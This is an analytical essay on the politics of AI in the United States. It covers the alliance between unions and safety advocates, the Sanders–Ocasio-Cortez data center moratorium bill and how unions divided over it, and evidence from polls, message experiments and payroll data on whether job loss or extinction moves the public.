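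The defense of this alliance holds as long as its members keep to the danger they all oppose. Unions have often worked with opponents on a single issue, and the Senate's nearly unanimous vote in 2025 against preempting state AI laws shows that the two parties can act together on AI. Voters who distrust teachers' unions may listen to Bannon, whom they cannot dismiss as a friend of organized labor.

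Javorsky's account of the mood in New Orleans is harder for a union to accept. She kept hearing that "we will not have the luxury of debating all of those other issues" unless they got AI right. That is obviously true if extinction is close. But the "other issues" include whether people may organize a union and what they are paid, and a worker who loses her job next spring does not see debating them as a luxury. The Bletchley signatories had complained in 2023 about this habit of putting present disputes second.

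### Principles broad enough for everyone

Even the least popular principle won approval from 94 percent of this mixed group, so the principles may not rule out much. "Shared Prosperity" could mean a tax on AI companies to Sanders and cheap services for everyone to a business that signed. At the assembly, Sanders and Bannon likewise both wanted AI controlled, but a treaty with China requires the cooperation that Bannon wants to end.

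The Project Liberty Institute, a technology nonprofit and signatory, supported the declaration but said parts of it, including those on liability, needed more work before they could become policy.

The declaration is more specific than this criticism suggests. It calls for criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm, an off-switch, and a prohibition on superintelligence. These demands are concrete enough for a company to violate and for Congress to turn into bills. Weingarten answered that in a campaign to force the government to act, "you start with a statement of principles." Nine months later she asked for something more definite than the declaration she had signed, which counts in favor of that approach.

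House Speaker Mike Johnson gave the most common reason for refusing such requests when he told CNN in September that Congress could not impose a moratorium because China would overtake the United States. Weingarten replied in December with a moral argument, that competition between nations must not become "an excuse" for failing to protect the public. Sanders's treaty addresses the practical objection, while Bannon accepts that there is a race and wants to win it by cutting China off. The declaration endorses neither approach, so its signatories can support a prohibition without agreeing on how to make other countries observe it.

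The coalition is even less committed to labor's demands. An organization can sign all 33 principles and still oppose collective bargaining, and some of the conservative signatories probably do. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute had to raise collective bargaining in a separate statement.

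## Data centers: unions divided over slowing AI

A data center is one or more buildings full of computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. AI developers need very large ones to train frontier models, and union electricians, plumbers and ironworkers build many of them. A law that stopped construction might slow AI, but some union members would certainly lose their next job. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed such a law in March 2026. A nurses' union and a professors' union endorsed it, while construction unions campaigned against such moratoriums. The AFL-CIO tried to keep its member unions united by asking for rules instead.

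### What the bill would stop

Sanders called for a national halt to data center construction in December 2025. Davidson (2025) reported in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* that Sanders was probably the first member of Congress to do so. His bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would ban building or upgrading AI data centers from the day it became law, including at sites already under construction.

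Under the ban, a site counts as an AI data center if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models at scale. It also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts, roughly what 16,000 American homes use on average, and has either liquid cooling or racks that can draw at least 20 kilowatts each. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser, who works on AI policy for the advocacy group Public Knowledge, objects that ordinary cloud computing centers also have these features. AI made up only about a quarter of data center work in 2025, so the ban could delay a data center meant for online banking.

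Existing data centers could keep running. The bill does not define "upgrading", and if a developer could replace old chips with new ones, it would keep gaining computing power without new construction.

The halt would last until Congress passed one or more laws that expressly ended it and did the following:

- made the federal government approve AI products before release, so that they do not threaten working families' health, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity"
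- prevented AI from displacing workers, and shared AI companies' wealth with the public
- ensured that later data centers would not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, would get no subsidies, would need the local community's approval, and would create union jobs

The condition about displacement is nearly impossible to meet if read literally. But a later Congress with enough votes could lift the ban even if the condition had not been met.

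The bill would also forbid exports of chips and computers for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws. Hardly any country would qualify for these exports at first, since the United States itself would not yet have such laws.

### Is catastrophic risk one of its reasons?

The bill to pause data center construction mentions the risk of extinction from AI but gives more space to job loss. Its findings begin by quoting ten prominent people in technology and business, six of whom predict or plan the replacement of human workers. Only Geoffrey Hinton estimates the risk of extinction, which he puts at 10 to 20 percent. A second list quotes the Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter and its statement on superintelligence. *williamkiely's shortform* points out that the 2023 letter asked for a pause on training models, not a pause on building data centers.

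The approval rule offers less protection against a catastrophe than it appears to, because it applies only to products before their release. A laboratory could still train a dangerous model and use it for its own research. SB 53 does require the largest developers to tell California about the risks of models they use internally.

The bill's sponsors have stressed different dangers at different times. In February, *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, began with land, water and electricity costs. Purser inferred from this order that Sanders's real concern was local construction. A reader of Asterisk replied that the bill itself opens with quotations about job loss and extinction, and *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), also from Sanders's office, mentions "the safety of humanity" in its first sentence.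 According to NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*, Sanders also called AI "literally an existential threat to the existence of the human race".

The emphasis changed again in June. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) summarizes the bill using the phrase "long-term economic and social stability" where Sanders's summary used "the future of humanity". Ocasio-Cortez mentions AI's "existential harm", but her examples are government surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electric bills.

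In *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Omaar (2026) makes the harsher charge that the sponsors chose the moratorium first and then collected enough unrelated fears to build support for it. The conditions do read that way in places. But Sanders has talked about extinction too often, and with too little obvious political benefit, for it to be only a way of winning support.

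The Associated Press wrote in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (PBS, 2026) that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber. The House version started with nine cosponsors. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles energy, also called for a national moratorium that week, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported that by August, midterm candidates of both parties were warming to the idea faster than the Democrats hoping to run for president.

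### The unions that want a halt

On April 16, Sanders held a press conference with several union presidents, including Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers and Randi Weingarten of the AFT. In Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*, Shuler calls the race to advance AI "reckless and dangerous". But the labor movement was divided over the moratorium. Only the leaders of National Nurses United and the Association of Flight Attendants explicitly supported a slowdown, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026).

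| Organization | Position on a data center moratorium |
|---|---|
| National Nurses United | Endorsed the bill |
| American Association of University Professors (AAUP) | Endorsed the bill |
| Association of Flight Attendants | President wants a slowdown; accounts of a formal endorsement conflict |
| American Federation of Teachers | Did not support it as of May, and deferred to the AFL-CIO |
| North America's Building Trades Unions | Champions data centers; several member unions campaign against moratoriums |
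| International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers | Opposes it |
| AFL-CIO | Opposes it, and wants conditions on how companies build and use AI |

Bloomberg Law reported in June that the flight attendants' union had not formally endorsed the bill, but Arria listed it among the bill's backers in August. The union may have endorsed the bill in between, or Arria may have counted the words of its president, Sara Nelson, as the union's own.

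National Nurses United explains its support in *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a fact sheet for Congress. Hospitals are using AI for staffing, charting, monitoring patients and watching employees, and the union believes they want to replace nurses or make their work less skilled. It also objects to Palantir, a data analysis company whose executives say it manages 21 percent of American hospital beds. Some of the union's contracts already forbid hospitals from introducing technology that overrides nurses' judgment, and the union wants the same protection in law.

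The union understands that the bill is meant to "enact a pause on A.I. development". But it writes that AI is "nowhere near" matching a nurse's expertise, so it would probably disagree with people who fear superintelligence about when it would be safe to lift the ban.

The AAUP gave a similar mixture of reasons. It complained that university administrators were signing multimillion-dollar AI contracts without clear educational uses, and listed job displacement, false output and the theft of intellectual property. It also described the bill as a pause for the safety of "local communities and humanity". The AAUP is an affiliate of the AFT, whose president, Randi Weingarten, said in May that her union had not called for the moratorium. Her later call for a pause on dangerous frontier AI did not mean she had changed her mind about construction, because a government can stop a training run without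 stopping data center construction.

### The unions that build them

North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), an alliance of construction unions, represents more than 3 million workers in the United States and Canada. Its chief of staff, Mike Monroe, told Bloomberg Law that data centers are "where a lot of the action is". Todd Vachon, a labor scholar at Rutgers University, said this matters so much to construction workers because they rely on the union to find them their next job, and when nobody is building they live on unemployment payments until those run out.

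Estimates of the boom's size differ. Bloomberg Law puts private spending on data center construction at $50 billion in April 2026 and its share of all American construction spending at 2.3 percent. *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* (Plautz, 2026) puts the share at nearly 30 percent. The two percentages must measure different things, since $50 billion is 30 percent of only about $167 billion, far less than the country spends on construction in a year. The larger one probably refers to a narrower category of construction. Not all data center construction jobs go to union members, who make up about 11 percent of construction workers, though that is almost twice their share in the rest of the private sector.

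In May, the electrical workers' union asked its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against any ban on data centers and for strong labor standards instead. Construction unions have also been effective in the states, where lawmakers introduced more than 300 data center bills in 2026, including proposed bans in 11 states. In Colorado, a state senator added tax incentives to her bill to win over labor, but the unions still opposed it and she withdrew it. Maine's unions supported a bill to study possible restrictions until legislators added a temporary ban. The governor then vetoed the bill.

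Politicians often belittle construction jobs as temporary, which annoyed Jason Shedlock, who leads the building trades in Maine. "The construction industry is about a string of temporary jobs," he told Plautz. An electrician finishes one building and goes to the next, so a halt means a layoff for her even if the finished data center would have employed few people.

The Sanders bill offers construction unions new labor standards, but only after the halt ends. Data centers built after that would have to pay the prevailing wage, train registered apprentices and use project labor agreements, which set pay and conditions for a whole site before work begins. In a hypothetical example, an electrician earns $100,000 a year and the halt leaves her without work for one year. If the new standards then raised her pay by 10 percent, she would need ten years to recover the lost income. She might find other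 work during the halt, but her loss would be immediate and the later raise isn't guaranteed.

Technology companies have quickly made use of this. NABTU and OpenAI announced a joint effort on labor standards and apprenticeships in March, the month Sanders introduced his bill. By October, unions including the electricians and plumbers had formed a partnership with OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to fight moratoriums, according to *Unions split over data centers, AI* (Bomey, 2026). Monroe said that unions also help companies by engaging with local communities, which labor observers told Bloomberg Law can mean rallying support at city council meetings. OpenAI was by then also paying for the AFT's training academy, so it had partners on both sides of the dispute.

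*Labor Must Lead Fight Against AI Bosses* (2026), an article in the communist newspaper Workers Vanguard, suggests a bolder use of this position. AI companies are in a great hurry, so the people who build and run their data centers could demand a say in how the companies develop and use AI. These workers do have leverage, but there is little sign that construction unions want to use it for anything except jobs, pay and training.

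### The AFL-CIO's program

At the National Press Club on April 28, Shuler called labor "anti-greed" rather than opposed to technology and said that AI should augment workers instead of replacing them, Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026) reports. Her federation wants limits on surveillance, protection against algorithmic discrimination, and a say for workers before employers introduce AI. It also opposes taking workers' data without consent and firing people "by app". With Congress doing little, it is pursuing these aims through union contracts and state laws.

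At the June convention, delegates added conditions for data centers, resolving that companies should build them with union labor and pay their share of energy and water costs. When Semafor's Eleanor Mueller suggested that Shuler would not support a moratorium, Shuler agreed. She said the federation did not want to set workers against communities and that "we can have both". The AAUP had also rejected a "false choice" between union jobs and control over technology, but concluded that construction should stop.

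The federation's program assumes that companies will keep building AI. A union can bargain over how an employer deploys an AI system only if the employer has one, and a rule that data centers must use union labor helps workers only if data centers are built. The program would still work if AI never became more capable than it is now, but it has no provision for stopping progress.

The building trades' size helps explain this. NABTU's 3 million members equal about a fifth of the AFL-CIO's nearly 15 million, although some of them are Canadian. Shuler could hardly endorse a ban on their best source of work, and her refusal gave the teachers a reason to hold back too. Nelson thought the resolution fell short and wanted all the unions to meet to discuss how AI was affecting each of them.

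### Where safety advocates stand

The bill quotes Hinton on extinction, but PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute do not appear to have taken a formal position on it. The debate has mostly happened in essays and forum posts by people who speak only for themselves.

*Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, a post published before the text of Sanders's bill, shares his fear of superintelligence but opposes the moratorium. It predicts that a one-year freeze would delay frontier AI by only a few months, because existing data centers would keep running and developers would put their money into research. The post gives more weight to the political risk. It says many people oppose data centers because of exaggerated claims about water, and that if the public came to see AI safety as part of the same left-wing cause, Congress might be less willing to regulate computing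 power later. The post favors an international treaty against superintelligence, and argues that the best outcome would be for the bill to make a pause respectable but not pass.

Andy Masley, who writes about data centers and the environment and is also very worried about advanced AI, thinks the backlash is neutral or somewhat harmful for safety. He fears that voters will treat a moratorium as the toughest position on AI and lose interest in rules for the models themselves. But he thinks a national moratorium with strict export controls, which is roughly what the Sanders bill proposes, might be good policy.

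Others would join the campaign for tactical reasons. *Why not take the AI fight to the ground* doesn't support a moratorium as policy but "can tolerate bits and pieces" of one if it strengthens the opposition to AI. A commenter on Purser's article defended the bill as a way to introduce people worried about jobs and the environment to the larger risks. A commenter on *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are the public faces of AI safety* said it confuses people when someone warns that AI might kill everyone and then opposes a moratorium. It probably does, though a person can consistently fear AI and doubt that a moratorium is the right response.

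The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* supports a temporary national halt to give states and towns time to pass their own rules. The institute, whose leaders had criticized the focus on extinction in 2023, thus wanted to stop construction, while several people who feared extinction did not. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* expresses doubt, for similar reasons, that Sanders can unite the industry's opponents.

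### Would a construction halt slow AI?

The case for a national ban on new data centers is that it would slow AI development. Developers have made models more capable partly by training them with more computing power. That requires more chips, which need buildings with enough electricity, and a ban would leave no legal place in the United States to put them. People who think nobody knows how to make superhuman AI safe would welcome almost any delay.

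Under a ban on new data centers, developers could shift existing computers from serving customers to training models. For example, a hypothetical company with 1,000 megawatts of data center capacity might use 600 to serve customers and 400 to train new models. It could expand training to up to two and a half times its current capacity without building anything. It wouldn't go that far because it would lose revenue, but the ban would affect customers well before it stopped the next model. Masley makes the same point about local bans, which he thinks make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary people while the most dangerous training continues.

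Companies can also get around state and local bans by building elsewhere. Masley cites computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's estimate that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI by about five to ten hours, even if companies built none of the blocked data centers elsewhere. Frontier training takes place at perhaps a dozen sites, and Masley doesn't know of anyone blocking one.

Purser argues that a national ban would send construction abroad in the same way. When Singapore paused new data centers between 2019 and 2022, companies kept building in the region, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed billions to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. She also expects capacity in the Middle East to triple within five years. But Singapore could not stop its neighbors from buying chips. The United States has much more control over advanced chips, and the bill's export ban is meant to use that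 control. Singapore's experience is therefore better evidence against a ban in Denver than against this bill.

Her other objection to the export ban is stronger. Other countries might accept American conditions about dangerous models, but Malaysia has no obvious reason to adopt American rules on union labor and electricity bills. Broader conditions also give other countries more reason to develop their own chips, as China is doing.

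### Does labor have one interest in slowing AI?

Unions are divided over building data centers. "One loses, the other might gain," Arthur Wheaton of Cornell told Bomey. Anne Lofaso, a law professor, told Bloomberg Law that the dispute was "truly existential" for the unions, referring to jobs.

Even unions that want a halt may want different results from it than safety advocates do. A ban that made AI scarcer and more expensive for hospitals while laboratories kept training new models would do almost nothing to prevent human extinction, but it might suit nurses well. It would not help them much with scheduling or surveillance software, which needs little computing power and may already belong to their hospitals.

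A pause on frontier training, of the kind Weingarten and PauseAI want, would let most data center construction continue at first. Some conflict would remain, because developers order the largest data centers partly to train larger models. If they stopped training those models, they might cancel some orders, and electricians would lose work. Customer demand for existing models would offset some of that loss.

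The building trades can accept safety rules much more easily when those rules don't restrict construction. The Iron Workers reportedly supported SB 1047, which would not have stopped work on any data center.

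## What polls, experiments and employment data say about the job-loss message

Advocates who open with job loss assume that people care about it more than about extinction, that hearing about it will make them act, and that AI will in fact eliminate jobs. In polls, about as many people say they worry about job loss as about extinction. Job loss beat extinction in two tests of campaign messages, but it ranked first among all the messages in only one. American payroll records show fewer openings for young workers in some occupations but no general loss of jobs.

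### What people say worries them

The Future of Life Institute polled 1,004 likely American voters online on February 19 and 20, 2026, shortly before it published the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The main question described two futures. In the first, AI serves people rather than replacing them, humans stay in charge, society protects children and privacy, and companies answer for the harm they cause. In the second, AI advances fast, there are few heavy rules, and markets decide what works. Eighty percent of respondents preferred the first, and 10 percent preferred the second.

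This result can't show what the voters were worried about. Someone who feared for her job would have picked the first description, and so would someone who feared extinction or only wanted to keep her children away from chatbots. The second description, as the institute summarizes it, also omits the cures and cheaper services that supporters of fast development usually promise. A separate question on superintelligence is more informative. Sixty-nine percent agreed with prohibiting it until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe, and 9 percent disagreed. But some of the 69 percent may have been thinking of jobs, and none of the results the institute reports compares concern about jobs with concern about extinction.

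The AFL-CIO surveyed more than 1,200 workers and announced the results in April. As Broadband Breakfast paraphrases the questions, 95 percent said a human should make decisions on hiring, firing and pay, and 94 percent said employers should tell workers if AI is monitoring them. Only 7 percent said their employers had told them. These results don't cover extinction or measure fear of job loss. Even if a human makes every firing decision, that person can still choose to replace a whole department with software.

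Both sponsors asked about rules they were already campaigning for, and respondents give up nothing by agreeing with a rule in a survey. The polls are decent evidence that the rules are popular, but they don't show much about which danger people take more seriously.

News organizations and universities have asked about extinction more directly. The research firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico from September 13 to 15, in a week when current and former Anthropic employees were warning that AI could kill everyone. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one, for a total of 63 percent. Forty-eight percent wanted to pause AI development, so at least 15 percent of respondents saw a moderate or greater risk but did not choose a pause.

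Two weeks later, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, led with the finding that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. It also found that they were concerned AI may take jobs.

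The Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public over AI and later signed the declaration, ran one of the few surveys to cover both job loss and loss of control of AI. It surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that 57 percent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs, and that around 60 percent were concerned about losing control of AI in this and other polls.

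That second figure is uncertain. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder on the forum LessWrong, reports that the same foundation found concern about loss of control had fallen from 67 to 36 percent in two years. The paper's account is probably more reliable, since two of its writers work at the foundation, but the two accounts are very unlikely to describe the same survey question.

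| Poll | Who answered | Worried about jobs | Worried about extinction or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic Foundation, 2025 | About 10,000 people in five countries | 57% | Around 60% (disputed) |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 2025 | Americans | 71% fear AI will permanently put too many people out of work | – |
| King's College London | Britons | 57% expect widespread unemployment | – |
| Public First for Politico, 2026 | 2,064 American adults | – | 63% see at least a moderate risk |
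| Quinnipiac, 2026 | Americans | – | 73% |

The Reuters/Ipsos figure comes from Trippenbach and colleagues, and the British one from King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds*. The percentages for the two dangers overlap, and a change in question wording or a week of bad news could produce differences as large as these. On this evidence, advocates can't assume that people worry more about their jobs.

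When the Seismic Foundation asked people which problems were important, without suggesting answers, they ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes a study comparing 16 concerns about AI, in which misinformation, scams and authoritarian control came out well ahead of the rest. Fifty-five percent of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, and only 2.4 percent worried more about themselves than about society. This casts some doubt on the idea that job loss works as an opening message because it is personal.

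### Which messages move people

The Seismic Foundation also tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. It wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly drawn messages each time.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

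This method ranks messages well but provides little evidence of how persuasive they are. Respondents had to choose a least compelling message every time, so a message could come last and still convince many of them. They also judged which messages would make them sign a petition or contact a representative, without having to do either. Because each theme had only three messages, one weak message could lower a theme's result considerably, as an odd line about an AI therapist did for the mental health theme.

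Trippenbach and colleagues argue that existential risk messages did poorly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. These explanations come from older psychological research. The message test did not measure them, and its ranking would have been the same if respondents had found the extinction messages unbelievable.

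The foundation's focus groups point to a weakness in the job-loss message, despite its good result. Participants cared deeply about employment, but they rarely saw the risk to their own jobs as a reason for political action and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A safety group that frightens people about their jobs may therefore lead them to retrain rather than act politically. Unions are better placed to deal with this because they exist to turn individual workers' problems into collective demands.

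Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, ran a randomized trial comparing people's willingness to act after reading about different harms from AI. The lab had argued in a funding request, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that advocates lacked empirical evidence on which strategies worked. According to the LessWrong post, the trial, dated March 2026, covered 3,467 British adults and followed a plan registered in advance. On the lab's index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

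The gap between job loss's score of 58 and extinction's 14 could reflect a small or large difference in how many people each message moved, so it doesn't show that job loss moved four times as many. Suppose a score of 0 meant that 25 percent of readers would act and a score of 100 meant that 30 percent would. Job loss would then move 27.9 percent and extinction 25.7 percent, a difference of about two people in a hundred. If the scale ran from 10 to 60 percent instead, the difference would be 22 people in a hundred, which is large enough that advocates should take it into account.

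The trial included a real action, signing a petition for AI regulation. More than a quarter of the participants had signed by the end, but this total does not show which text persuaded them. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

Job loss outperformed extinction as a message in two countries and by two quite different methods, which is fairly good evidence that it makes the better opening. But in Britain, environmental harm outperformed both. That is awkward for an alliance with labor, since people angry about data centers' use of water and electricity tend to campaign against the ones that construction unions want to build. In a May 2026 Gallup poll cited in the post, seven in ten Americans opposed data centers near their communities.

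The post also contrasts the 300 people at PauseAI's London march with the 1,800 who signed a petition against a data center in a small Pennsylvania town. Signing a petition is much easier than marching, so the difference in numbers proves less than it seems to. The superintelligence statement is a better comparison, because it has far more signatures than the Pennsylvania petition but has not stopped anything, while the petition stopped the data center.

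Another result from Social Change Lab suggests a message about autonomous weapons rather than jobs or extinction. In research by the lab seen by Transformer, autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public view AI as a threat. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) concluded that AI-enabled warfare was therefore the issue most likely to prompt protest. That does not necessarily follow, because people may not act on the danger that frightens them most. Few Americans have heard much about AI-enabled warfare yet. Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026) cites a survey in which 8 percent had heard "a lot" about the American military's use of AI in the war with Iran.

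Unions have worried about the opposite, that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms workers already suffer. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in experiments with 10,800 American and British participants. Reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about present harms. A review of research on how people perceive AI, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), treats this as evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument. It leaves open whether talk of extinction shifts funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

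The unions' letter to the Bletchley summit was mostly about that second kind of distraction, in which safety advocates take up places in policy discussions. Hoes and Gilardi have answered the charge that safety advocates make the public care less about workers. Testing the other charge requires different evidence, such as a count of who gets invited and which bills get a hearing.

Advocates know that job loss gets more attention than extinction, but no published experiment appears to have tested whether people who worry about jobs go on to support a pause on frontier models, which PauseAI's approach depends on. Researchers could give one group a text about job loss, a second group a text about extinction, and a third group both texts in that order, then ask everyone to sign a petition for a pause. The test would be especially worth running on union members.

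### What payroll records show

The most cited evidence that AI is already reducing employment is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The Stanford economists used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to follow a fixed set of firms with between 3.5 and 5 million employees in total from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do, and compared employment across the groups for workers of different ages.

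Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell by about 11 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the three least exposed groups, it grew by about 10 percent. Newspapers quote the gap as 19 percent because, for every 100 young workers in 2022, there were 89 in the most exposed groups and 110 in the least exposed, and 89 is 19 percent less than 110. A year earlier, the gap was 15 percent.

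About half of this 19 percent gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that 19 percent of young people lost their jobs. Suppose 200 young people starting work would normally divide equally between the two kinds of occupation. If ten of them can't get software jobs and become electricians' apprentices instead, the groups end up with 90 and 110 workers. The gap is then 18 percent, even though all 200 have jobs. In the actual records, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was only about 2 percent below its 2022 level. The gap could therefore widen while unemployment among recent graduates barely changed, and a study that found no jump in graduate unemployment would not refute this one.

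Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no sign of economy-wide job loss. Employment in their sample rose by about 6 percent overall, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Experienced workers had no gap comparable to the one among young workers. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and pay did not adjust in the same way. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where AI mostly assists the worker.

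That last pattern is the best reason to suspect that AI is responsible. The gap also remains when the economists exclude technology firms or account for remote work and higher interest rates, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

But this is still a comparison of trends. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* explains that such studies combine ratings of AI exposure with employment data to see whether the two move together. They can't show what each employer would have done without AI. The economists call their findings descriptive and list several reasons for caution. Exposed and unexposed occupations had already followed somewhat different paths before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they account for how much education an occupation requires, which could mean that the market for graduates has weakened for other reasons, or that AI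 is replacing the kind of knowledge people learn at college. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, and the sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations.

Critics disputed the first version as soon as it appeared in August 2025, Fortune (2026) reports. A brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have since found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in exposed occupations in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That start date slightly weakens the case that AI is the cause, because ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year. AI probably explains some of the gap, but nobody has shown how much.

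### If the losses come late or stay small

These findings are a problem for a campaign that relies on unions, because most of the people they concern don't belong to one. Graduates who can't get hired don't join unions, and the economists found no comparable gap among the experienced workers who vote at union meetings. An organizer who tells 45-year-old accountants that AI is already taking their jobs will be speaking mostly to people who are still employed.

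Governments could miss the losses too. California's new law on mass layoffs will require employers to identify the jobs they cut because of AI, but not the jobs they never advertised. Broadband Breakfast describes a federal bill from November 2025 that would do better by having the Labor Department publish quarterly figures on AI-related hiring as well as layoffs.

The losses may also be real but too gradual to cause alarm. Shuler has cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could displace about 7 percent of American workers within ten years, and compared this to everyone in Pennsylvania losing their jobs. Spread evenly, though, that is 0.7 percent of workers a year, which a good year for hiring could hide. Losses that slow would badly damage Sterri and Skjelbred's plan and weaken the case for gradual disempowerment. So far, the data fit the first stage of Drago and Laine's prediction, in which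 companies hire fewer junior staff, but not the later stages, in which people in more senior roles lose their jobs.

Advocates could lose credibility if unemployment stays low, even though that would not make a dangerous model any safer. If they spend three years telling union members that mass unemployment is coming, and it doesn't come, those members have little reason to believe them about extinction, which is much harder to check. PauseAI partly avoids this problem because it doesn't claim that one leads to the other, but people may remember only the prediction about their jobs.

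A safer, more modest claim is that employers seem to be closing off the usual way into some professions, and that AI is a likely reason. This message might also be more effective. In the Seismic Foundation's test, jobs and children were the two strongest themes, and people over 65 with adult children responded most strongly to both. Many union members who are secure in their own jobs have a son or daughter looking for a first job. The foundation tested the two themes separately, so we don't know whether combining them would work better still, but testing this would cost little.
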